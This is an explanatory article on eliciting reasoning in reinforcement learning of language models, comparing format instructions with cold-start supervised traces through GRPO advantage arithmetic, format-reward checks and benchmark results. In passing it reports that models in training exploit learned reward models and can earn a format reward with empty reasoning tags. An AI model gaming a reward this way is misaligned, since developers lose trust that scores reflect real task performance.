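# Format instructions versus cold-start data for eliciting reasoning in reinforcement learning of instruction-tuned models

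## What are the two ways to make a model reason before it answers?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it picks each token according to probabilities that depend on everything before it. Many of the strongest models now write out some working before they commit to an answer. The working helps. When Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, stopped one family of reasoning models from writing any, accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school word problems and by 32% on geometry. (Those models had learned to rely on their working, so the drop may overstate what it's worth to models in general.)

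Developers train models to reason before answering largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, an automatic check marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training works on what the model already writes, so if the model answers immediately, there is no reasoning to reward. Developers have two main ways to solve this problem. They can tell the model to put its reasoning in tags and its answer in a box, or they can first train it to imitate examples of reasoning, usually written by another model.

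All the examples below use the same question: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? A quick answer is 53, the sum of the 33 multiples of 3 and the 20 multiples of 5. A brief check shows that this counts the six multiples of 15 twice, so the correct answer is 47.

### The models and the training

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained to continue text from the web, books and code. Given a question, it might answer it, or it might treat the question as the start of a worksheet and write a second one. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained to follow requests, so it replies as an assistant would, perhaps with two lines of explanation and an answer. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In models with a lot of reasoning training, the trace can be thousands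 of tokens long and include checks, expressions of doubt and new attempts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Developers collect questions paired with responses, and training makes each token of those responses more probable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as minimising −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. If a response in the data contains a subtraction of six and ends in 47, the model becomes more likely to write that subtraction, but the training doesn't check whether it can reach 47 unaided.

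Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a correct answer but no example response. The model writes its own response, called a rollout, and a program compares the final answer with 47 and returns 1 or 0. DeepSeek-AI, the Chinese company behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), preferred fixed rules like this to a neural network that judges quality, because a model in training tends to find ways to score well with such a network without doing the task. The drawback of the simple check is that it covers only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches 47 by luck gets the same reward as one that reaches it by counting.

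### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of the experiments in this field use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works by comparing a model's responses to the same question with one another:

1. Sample a group of responses to one question. DeepSeek's researchers drew 64 per question for DeepSeekMath and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Suppose here that the model writes eight.
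2. Score each one. Two end in 47 and get 1. Six end in 53 or some other wrong number and get 0.
3. Subtract the group's mean, which is 0.25. The correct responses now stand at +0.75 and the wrong ones at −0.25.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.43. The correct responses come out at +1.73 and the wrong ones at −0.58.
5. Update the model, so that the tokens in the two correct responses become more probable and the tokens in the six wrong ones less so.

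The number that comes out of step 4 is the advantage. For response *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the program never divides by zero.

GRPO limits how far an update pushes each token's probability. It divides the token's probability under the new model by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout, and stops pushing once this ratio has moved too far in the favoured direction. With a limit of 0.2, a common setting, a rollout that favours a token with a 10% probability stops pushing it up once it reaches 12%. Some developers also add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

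The most important feature of this arithmetic for reasoning is that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not it helped produce the answer. If a response rambles, makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches 47, the rambling and the mistakes get +1.73 along with the answer.

A correct response also gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rare. If only one response in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct response if seven had been correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

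The original version of GRPO averages each rollout's contribution over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 200 tokens gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias that can make incorrect responses longer and longer, and proposes a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Traces that grow during training are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that a model reasons better.

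### Why the starting behaviour matters

If all eight responses to the question are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes both cases and notes that training systems often throw such groups away after using compute to generate them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, fine-tunes on example traces before any reinforcement learning because of the all-wrong case. On hard queries, its instruction-tuned model gave correct responses almost no probability.

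As with answers, reinforcement learning strengthens a habit of careful reasoning only when the habit appears in the rollouts and affects the score. If none of the eight rollouts includes a check for numbers that appear in both lists, no update can favour checking. If one rollout includes the check and gets the correct answer, 47, while the other seven get 53, the update reinforces checking as strongly as possible. If all eight get 47, some with the check and some without, checking isn't reinforced.

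Some direct evidence suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens existing abilities more than it creates new ones. In *DeepSeekMath*, it made the model's most frequent answer over repeated tries correct more often, but it did not raise the share of questions on which at least one try succeeded. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct responses it could already produce. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar across 13 related models. The base model solved 56% of grade-school problems on a single try and the finished reasoning model solved 93%, but given 16 tries, every model solved between 94% and 97%. I wouldn't rely on that second result for hard mathematics, because scores so close to 100% leave little room for a new ability to show.

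Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also produce habits that the starting model lacks. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait", a common sign that a model is about to reconsider, back to the pretraining and mid-training of a base model. Other researchers have reported that self-checking emerges during reinforcement learning of very large models, but did not measure how often the base model did this beforehand. The scale of training also makes the question harder to settle. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no supervised stage, trained for 10,400 steps on 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in all. A habit that shows up once in 10,000 responses would appear about 500 times in such a run, and each reward would make it more common, but in a short run on a small model it might never appear.

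### Telling and showing

The method that takes less preparation is a format instruction, a prompt that tells the model to put its reasoning in tags and its answer in tags or a box. Reinforcement learning then starts immediately, usually with a small extra reward for following the format. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, published by the Chinese company Skywork AI in July 2025, compared this method with cold-start data on a model that handles images as well as text. Skywork AI called the method "self-incentivized", since the model has to come up with the reasoning itself, and reported that it failed to produce long reasoning traces in the company's instruction-tuned model.

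Given the question about 3 and 5, a model under this instruction might open its tags, list the multiples, notice the overlap and box 47. It might also write only "I need to count the numbers divisible by 3 or 5" between the tags and then box 53. This second trace is trivial because it satisfies the format but contains no steps toward a solution. The instruction specifies where the reasoning goes, but its content depends on what the model already tends to write.

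The other method supplies the content. Developers collect example reasoning traces, called cold-start data, and fine-tune the model on them before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek's researchers used thousands for DeepSeek-R1. One example might ask how many numbers up to 60 are divisible by 4 or by 6, and its trace might run like this:

> There are 15 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 6, which makes 25. Wait, 12 is in both lists, and so are 24, 36, 48 and 60. I counted five numbers twice, so the answer is 20.

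After training on enough of these traces, the model is more likely to stop at 53 and look for an overlap, even before it has received any reward. GRPO can then compare rollouts that include the check with rollouts that don't. Imitation is also risky, because the model may learn to write "Wait" without doing the arithmetic that should follow, and then confirm 53 in a longer response.

Format instructions and cold-start data can be used together. Skywork's researchers also rewarded the model they had fine-tuned on reasoning traces for using the tags. The important difference in the experiments is whether the model learned to imitate reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began.

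### Three places to start from

Results from one kind of model are often applied to another, so it helps to distinguish three starting points: a base model, an instruction-tuned model without reasoning training, and a model that has already learned to reason. The same format instruction may produce quite different text from each. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no supervised traces first, is called zero RL.

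The labels "base" and "instruct" don't reliably show whether a model has already been trained on reasoning traces. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose full training history the Allen Institute for AI publishes. The family has a Base model, a Think model that writes a trace before answering, an RL-Zero model trained straight from Base, and an Instruct model that its developers call "non-reasoning". The developers built Instruct from a version of Think that had already learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces, then trained it to answer without a trace. In a test on an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version, the earlier reasoning training raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 60.3 to 65.9. The developers also deliberately mixed thinking traces into the last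 part of Base's training. An experiment that starts from "a base model" or "an instruct model" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what data the model was trained on.

### Two opposite meanings of "cold start"

Researchers use "cold start" in two different senses. In DeepSeek's usage, cold-start data is the traces a model imitates before reinforcement learning. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) likewise treats supervised fine-tuning as the cold start. For Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, "cold-start RL" is reinforcement learning with no supervised stage, and Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, use the phrase the same way. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) calls DeepSeek-R1-Zero the cold-start model, while in DeepSeek's own paper, DeepSeek-R1 is the model that gets the cold-start data.

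Four of these works cover every combination of starting model and meaning:

| Work | Model at the start | What "cold start" means |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Base | Supervised traces come first |
| *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* | Instruction-tuned | Supervised traces come first |
| Kazakov and Javat | Base | No supervised traces |
| Cai and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | No supervised traces |

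From here on, "cold-start data" means what it does for DeepSeek, example reasoning traces used for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Kazakov and Javat's "cold-start training" is zero RL. Self-incentivised reasoning is reasoning that a model produces during reinforcement learning in response to a format instruction, without example traces. It includes the "cold-start RL" of Cai and colleagues, because they started with an instruction-tuned model and rewarded it for using the tags.

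## How do a format instruction and a format reward work?

During reinforcement learning, developers put the same few lines of instruction around every question, and a short program checks whether each response follows them.

### What the model reads

Many later projects copied the template from *DeepSeek-R1*. It describes a conversation in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user an answer. It names the tags for each part, states the question, and ends where the assistant's reply should begin. This transcript format suits a base model, such as the one DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from, because a tagged reply is the natural continuation. DeepSeek's researchers included no advice on how to reason, so that they could observe what training alone would produce.

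An instruction-tuned model can follow a format instruction given in its prompt. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (November 2026), Lau, Nguyen and Low trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that reads images as well as text. Their prompt begins "You FIRST think about the reasoning process as an internal monologue", then says that the reasoning "MUST BE enclosed" in think tags and the answer "MUST BE put" in a box. Liu, Chen and colleagues used almost the same words in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (October 2026). Both prompts emphasize where the reasoning goes, but neither includes a length, a method or a request to check the answer.

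Some models don't produce the tags even when told to. Lau and colleagues had this problem with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and two other models, so they removed the tags from the prompt and asked those models only to think first and box the answer. The format reward for these models checks only for a box, so a response can earn it in full without any reasoning.

Developers can also write the opening tag themselves, at the end of the prompt. The version of DeepSeek's template that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested does this, so the model's first word falls inside the trace, but the model can still close the tag after one sentence. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added variants like this to their training and found that training sped up.

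### How a program turns tags into a reward

Lau and colleagues check the format with a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against text. Their pattern for Qwen2.5-VL requires an opening think tag, any text, a closing think tag, any text, and a box containing any text. The program returns 1.0 if the whole response fits the pattern and 0.0 otherwise.

The pattern uses `.*` to match any text, including none. A response that opens its tags, closes them immediately and boxes 53 therefore gets the same full format reward as one with a page of careful counting. But the whole response has to fit the pattern, so putting "Let's work this out" before the opening tag reduces the format reward to zero.

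The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* describes the same all-or-nothing approach, with a reward of 1 for a response that follows the template and 0 for one that doesn't. Lu and colleagues give partial credit instead. Their program awards part of the reward for each required tag that appears exactly once. It doesn't check the order of the tags, because the models learned the right order without any reward for it.

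The choice between an all-or-nothing check and partial credit matters mostly at the start of training. Suppose a template requires four tags, and one of eight rollouts has three of them while the others have none. An all-or-nothing check gives all eight a zero, so the model learns nothing about the format from this group. Partial credit gives the rollout with three tags a higher reward, so the update makes those tags more likely. Once the model uses all four tags every time, the two methods give identical rewards. Neither method evaluates the text between the tags.

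The accuracy check can also depend on the format. Lu and colleagues read the answer only from the box, so a model that writes a correct 47 outside the box loses the accuracy reward as well. Skywork AI accepts an answer if either fixed rules or a second language model marks it correct, so a correct answer in the wrong format is more likely to be accepted.

### How much the tags are worth

DeepSeek's researchers added the accuracy reward and the format reward with equal weight. Skywork AI gave accuracy a weight of 0.8 and format 0.2, and both Liu and colleagues and Lau and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.1. If the accuracy check can read an answer without tags, the four kinds of response score as follows:

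| Response | Equal weights | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with tags | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, without tags | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, with tags | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the format and accuracy rewards have equal weights, a wrong answer in the right tags scores as much as a correct answer without them. In the other two settings, the correct answer scores much higher.

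The developers used a format reward mostly for practical reasons. DeepSeek's researchers wanted a clearly marked thought process that they could interpret and analyse. Liu and colleagues wanted responses that a program could parse reliably. Lau and colleagues gave the format reward a low weight because, they said, it "only enforces structured generations". A reward with these aims seems unlikely to make the reasoning longer or more careful, and the arithmetic suggests that it doesn't do so directly.

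### Four rollouts under the 0.8 and 0.2 reward

Suppose a model writes four responses to the question about multiples of 3 and 5, whose correct answer is 47:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| In tags, lists the multiples, notices the overlap, answers 47 | 1.0 | +0.76 |
| In tags, writes "I need to count the numbers divisible by 3 or 5", answers 47 | 1.0 | +0.76 |
| In tags, adds 33 and 20, answers 53 | 0.2 | −1.68 |
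| No tags, answers 47 | 0.8 | +0.15 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The response without tags still gets a positive advantage because it is correct, but only a fifth as large as the correct responses with tags get. Over many updates the model learns to use the tags. With equal weights it would learn this more abruptly, since the correct response without tags would get an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong one.

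Now suppose the fourth response uses the tags too. Its reward rises to 1.0, and the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. The accuracy reward alone would have given exactly the same numbers. Writing *a* for a response's accuracy and *w* for the weight on accuracy, the reward of every response with tags is *wa* + (1 − *w*). The last part is the same for all of them, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, and *w* then cancels in the division:

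$$A_i = \frac{w\,(a_i - \bar{a})}{w\,\mathrm{std}(a)} = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{\mathrm{std}(a)}$$

Liu and colleagues point this out in an appendix. When six of eight responses are correct, the same proportion as three of four, they list an advantage of 0.58 for each correct response and −1.73 for each incorrect one.

Once every response follows the format, the format reward has no further effect. The response in which the model found the overlap and the one in which it wrote a generic sentence both get +0.58, because the reward has no term for length, checking or showing the working. Checking becomes more common only if it leads to more correct answers, so training does little to encourage it on questions the model already gets right in one sentence.

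On hard questions, the same cancellation can remove the effect of the low weight on format, because when every response is wrong, only the format reward can vary within the group. Suppose eight responses are all wrong and only one uses the tags. That one gets a reward of 0.2 and the others get 0, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is +2.65. A single correct answer among eight would get the same advantage if all eight used the tags. Early in training, a model can therefore learn a lot about using the tags from questions that don't improve its mathematics.

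The results of Lau and colleagues fit a reward that is indifferent to length. They took text problems that a model could solve, turned them into images that the same model got wrong, and trained it on those images. They then tested each model on 500 competition problems, also shown as images:

| Model | Tags in training | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
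| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes | 39.9% → 58.8% | 519 → 577 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 58.3% → 64.8% | 579 → 633 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 70.9% → 82.4% | 985 → 889 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | No | 37.3% → 49.9% | 690 → 655 |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 19 percentage points, while response length rose in some cases and fell in others, by about a tenth at most. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens, so the experiment couldn't have produced very long traces. They also didn't train the same model with and without tags, so the table can't show whether the tags affected the results. But it shows that a model can become much more accurate under this kind of reward without writing much more.

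A reward that ignores length doesn't prevent growth either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, although DeepSeek's researchers rewarded only accuracy and format.

### Why short correct answers get a harder push

The original GRPO divides each response's advantage by its length, which lightens the penalty on long wrong answers and also favours short correct ones. Suppose the response that found the overlap has 300 tokens and the one with the generic sentence has 20. Both have an advantage of +0.58, but after the division each token of the long response gets about 0.002, while each token of the short one gets 0.029, fifteen times as much.

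*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It also reports the pattern in a simpler fine-tuning method, where training on correct and incorrect responses together produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

Whether the bias favors short or long responses therefore depends on how often the model is right. If the model answers most training questions correctly in a line or two, most of its responses get positive advantages, and the shortest ones gain the most per token. A model that is usually wrong gets mainly penalties and drifts toward longer responses. When a capable instruction-tuned model is given a format instruction and fairly easy questions, the bias should work against long traces.

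*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removes the bias with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation. The researchers compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using DeepSeek's template and a reward for accuracy only. Responses grew under both while the reward was rising, but only the original GRPO kept lengthening them after the reward began to level off. Wrong answers in particular stayed much shorter under Dr. GRPO. The researchers also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO adapts. Some of the projects that reported lengthening traces as a sign of emerging reasoning had used this code.

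The bias seems to affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on only correct or only incorrect responses, then repeated the experiment with Dr. GRPO to see whether the length bias explained the results. The accuracy trends stayed the same.

Dropping the standard deviation also keeps advantages in proportion to the reward weights. In the group of eight wrong responses where only one has tags, Dr. GRPO gives the tagged response an advantage of 0.175 instead of 2.65. If all eight responses had tags and only one was correct, the correct one would get 0.7. That is four times as much, the same ratio as the weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format.

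These corrections are now common but not universal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, presents Dr. GRPO as the fix for both biases. According to Lu and colleagues, most reinforcement learning libraries now average over all the tokens in a set of responses together, so a token counts the same in a long response as in a short one. Liu and colleagues used that method, but Skywork AI and Lau and colleagues give formulas that divide by each response's length.

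### What a template does before any training

The template can also change how well a model performs before it receives a single reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of base models specialised in mathematics, using five benchmarks. The researchers tried DeepSeek's template, a plainer one from Qwen that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and no template at all. They also tried the older technique of showing the model four solved examples first. The average scores, in per cent, were:

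| What surrounds the question | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Nothing | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more than a third of the problems when given only the question, and almost none with DeepSeek's template. The researchers suspect that Qwen's developers had pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt most like their training data. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, answered questions more often with the template, because without it they tended to continue the text of the question.

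The researchers then trained the 1.5B model with Dr. GRPO under each of the three templates, and with a suitable set of questions all three versions reached about 40%. That is 32 points above the model's starting score with DeepSeek's template, but only 7 points above its starting score with the bare question. Much of the 32-point gain was recovery from the damage done by the template, and the researchers warn against crediting all of it to reinforcement learning.

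A poorly matched template also made the choice of training questions more important. Under DeepSeek's template, the model's performance levelled off lower when the training questions were narrow. Under Qwen's template, it did best after training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which were much easier than the test questions. The researchers' explanation is that with a familiar template the model already had the ability it needed, so easy problems were enough to reinforce it, but with an unfamiliar one it had to rebuild that ability, which took broader practice.

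DeepSeek's template did bring out some reflection in the model it was made for. The same researchers gave it to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 500 competition problems. The base model wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. This makes it harder to credit reinforcement learning with creating such phrases, or to take them as proof of better reasoning.

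### Does the wording matter?

The exact wording of a template may not matter much in the end if training can bring three very different templates to the same score. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five instructions on the base model Qwen2.5-7B. One called for reasoning in think tags, as DeepSeek's does. The others called for a plan, program code, relevant knowledge, or the use of nonexistent examples, each with its own tags. The researchers trained a separate model with each instruction on about 30,000 mathematics problems, with a reward that weighted accuracy and format equally. They also trained a control model with no instruction and no format reward.

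The table gives each model's score on AIME 2024, a hard competition with 30 questions, on the 500-question MATH test, and on average over five benchmarks that also covered coding and science:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 55.6 | 40.6 |
| No instruction | 26.7 | 70.4 | 45.4 |
| Think | 20.0 | 73.2 | 47.0 |
| Plan | 20.0 | 69.6 | 45.6 |
| Code | 16.7 | 66.2 | 46.6 |
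| Knowledge | 16.7 | 71.0 | 44.0 |
| Non-existent examples | 20.0 | 71.2 | 47.6 |

Training without any instruction (the control) raised the average by 4.8 points, and training with the think instruction raised it by 6.4. The control therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement without telling the model to reason in tags. The averages for the five instructions span 3.6 points, and the highest came from a nonsensical request for non-existent examples. Taveekitworachai and colleagues write that the control beat every instruction on both mathematics tests. Their figures support this only for AIME, where the control leads the think instruction by two questions. On MATH, three of the five instructions beat the control.

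The instructions had a clearer effect on what the models wrote. When asked how many divisors 196 has, the model trained with plan tags wrote a numbered plan, and the one trained with code tags wrote a loop that tested every number up to 196. The wording can therefore determine the kind of text inside the tags while changing average accuracy only modestly. Scores from prompting the untrained model were little help in predicting which wording would work best after training. The request for knowledge went from the highest score of the five to the lowest. The researchers chose a base model to avoid the effects of earlier instruction tuning and left instruction-tuned models for future work. A model that already has a settled way of answering might respond differently.

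Lu and colleagues asked whether a model should be trained with only one instruction. They collected 13 templates, including DeepSeek-style tags, free-form reasoning, the phrase "Let's think step by step", and instructions to check the work inside a separate pair of tags. For one model they expanded the collection to 35. Each time a question came up in training, the program picked a template at random and used it for the whole group of responses, so that GRPO still compared responses to the same question and template. Each template had its own format reward.

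They trained three small models on the same 8,500 competition problems and compared the results with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. These are the average scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before | GRPO | DAPO | Mixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.9 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
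| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.2 | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

DAPO is the fairer comparison because the mixed-template method also uses DAPO's looser limit on raising a token's probability. Mixing templates added 1.1 to 3.8 points over DAPO. The distilled model gained the most. It had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and it was trained with 35 templates instead of 13.

The researchers attribute the improvement to more stable training. A model trained on only one template can adapt to quirks of its wording and format reward, and in their experiments such models eventually got worse. With many templates, the quirks partly average out, and the models kept improving for longer. When the researchers removed the format rewards that matched each template, the models ignored the different instructions and training collapsed early again.

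## How is cold-start data made, and what does it change?

Cold-start data lets developers train a model on useful reasoning without waiting for it to appear in the model's own rollouts. How much the model learns depends on which parts of each example it is trained to reproduce, where the reasoning traces came from, and which traces the developers discarded.

### Which tokens the model learns from

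A cold-start example contains a question, a trace and an answer, but the model normally learns to write only the last two. Developers give each token a mask of 1 if the model should learn to write it and 0 if the model only needs to read it. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), which trains a medical agent, sets out the loss in full. For a single example it is

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

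where *y_t* is a token, *y_{<t}* is everything before it, and *m_t* is its mask. The medical agent's training also masks patient records and text returned by tools, because the agent will receive that text and never has to write it.

In the earlier example trace about multiples of 4 and 6, the word "Wait" comes just before the correction from 25 to 20. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 2% at that point. The loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, compared with 0.05 for a token with 95% probability. Training pushes up a token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push on "Wait" is about 20 times as strong as on the 95% token. Supervised training raises the probability of "Wait" every time the example comes up, so a fairly small set of examples can establish a habit that is rare in the model's own writing.

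The formula has no term for correctness, so a trace that stopped at 25 would train the model just as effectively as one that reached 20. Developers therefore have to remove mistakes from the data beforehand. During supervised training, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, but in reinforcement learning it has to continue from tokens it generated itself, including its mistakes.

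Some developers expect cold-start training to teach a model little more than a new format. For *InftyThink+* (2026), researchers cut existing reasoning traces into segments, added a summary after each one, and trained a model on the reasoning and summaries. The model could then write valid output in this format, but the researchers thought it had only learned to imitate it, and they relied on reinforcement learning for the rest.

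How the loss is averaged also affects the result, because a reasoning trace can be a hundred times longer than an ordinary reply. Developers split training across many processors. If each processor first averages the loss over its own tokens, one with 300 tokens of chat has as much influence as one with 30,000 tokens of reasoning, so each chat token counts 100 times as much as a reasoning token. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) averaged over the tokens on all processors together when training a model with 7 billion parameters. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 4 to 10% over the first 3,750 training steps.

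### How DeepSeek made its examples

The reasoning in DeepSeek's cold-start data came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces often led to correct answers but were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the researchers turned them into examples:

1. They collected thousands of varied reasoning questions.
2. R1-Zero answered each question several times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance there is in the choice of tokens, and at 1.0 the model follows its own probabilities without favouring the likeliest ones.
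3. A program removed responses with wrong answers. For mathematics it compared expressions algebraically, so an answer could match in a different form. Other rules caught repeated text and mixed languages.
4. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
5. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, using the annotators' versions as examples. DeepSeek-V3, the company's instruction-tuned model, also tidied the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question.
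6. R1-Zero gave only a bare answer after its trace, so a language model added a short worked solution. Its prompt ruled out any steps that weren't in the trace.
7. Human annotators checked the rewritten examples.

On the question about multiples of 3 and 5, R1-Zero might have written "33, 20, overlap 6, so 47", half in Chinese. The finished example might begin "I need to count the multiples of 3 and of 5", work through the two lists, and continue "Wait, I've counted 15 twice." The researchers preferred traces written in the first person throughout that started by making sense of the problem, then gave detailed reasoning with reflection and checks. DeepSeek-R1 therefore learned to imitate an edited version of the working that had led to each answer.

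The researchers also wanted the model to be brief on easy questions, rather than write thousands of tokens about a simple sum. For sums such as 5 + 4, they showed DeepSeek-V3 a few sample responses and had it write more in the same form. The sample trace for 5 + 4 does the addition in three sentences.

Code needed a different correctness check, since many programs can solve the same problem. The researchers collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites, but the original tests weren't public, so they had an older DeepSeek model write programs that generated test inputs. They discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest kept those that exposed faults in known incorrect solutions.

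The researchers describe their motive for using cold-start data as "primarily product-driven". They thought users would find a first-person trace more intuitive and engaging, while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. They also warned that this style could lead users to trust the model more than they should. Better reasoning was not the main aim, which matters when people cite DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that models need cold-start data to reason.

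Skipping cold-start examples may not always make a model's output hard to read. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model trained by zero RL produced consistently clear and concise solutions in its developers' evaluation.

DeepSeek's pipeline also makes it hard to treat format instructions and example traces as alternatives. R1-Zero learned to reason from a template and rewards, and R1 then learned from R1-Zero's edited output. Generating those thousands of examples took little compute compared with the roughly 5.3 million rollouts used to train R1-Zero.

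### What happened to accuracy

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage of training. Dev1 is the model after the cold-start stage, and Dev2 is the same model after reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. The table gives scores from *DeepSeek-R1* on two mathematics competitions (AIME and China's CNMO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions (IF-Eval):

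| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

After the cold start, the model scored 18.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 25.1 points higher on IF-Eval. Reinforcement learning then closed about four fifths of the gap on AIME, but only about half of the gaps on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. The finished DeepSeek-R1 still scored below R1-Zero on those two benchmarks.

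DeepSeek's researchers call Dev1's lower mathematics scores a partial degradation and attribute it to the small size of the cold-start dataset. But Dev1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, as R1-Zero was, rather than from R1-Zero itself. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. Training on a few thousand traces raised that score by 43 points, compared with the 62 points R1-Zero gained over its whole run. The 15.6% may understate what the base model could do, since DeepSeek's template sharply lowered the scores of some other base models. Even so, the examples seem to have taught Dev1 a lot of mathematics for their number, and it scored lower than R1-Zero because it hadn't yet had R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

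The explanation about size is plausible, but DeepSeek didn't report repeating the stage with a larger set. A later supervised stage used about 800,000 samples, including 600,000 reasoning traces. The researchers generated these traces with the model from the first stage of reinforcement learning and filtered them for correctness. The resulting model scored 78.1 on AIME. This fits their explanation, but the new data differed in more than size, since the traces came from a better-trained model and the samples also covered writing and other general tasks.

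Dev2 still scored 3.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME, only about one question on a 30-question test. This gap is even harder to interpret because the two models had different reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Dev2 an extra reward for keeping its trace in one language, which their experiments showed slightly lowered performance. They also limited its responses to 32,768 tokens. R1-Zero had the same limit until step 8,200, when they doubled it and accuracy jumped. Dev2 might have matched R1-Zero under the same conditions.

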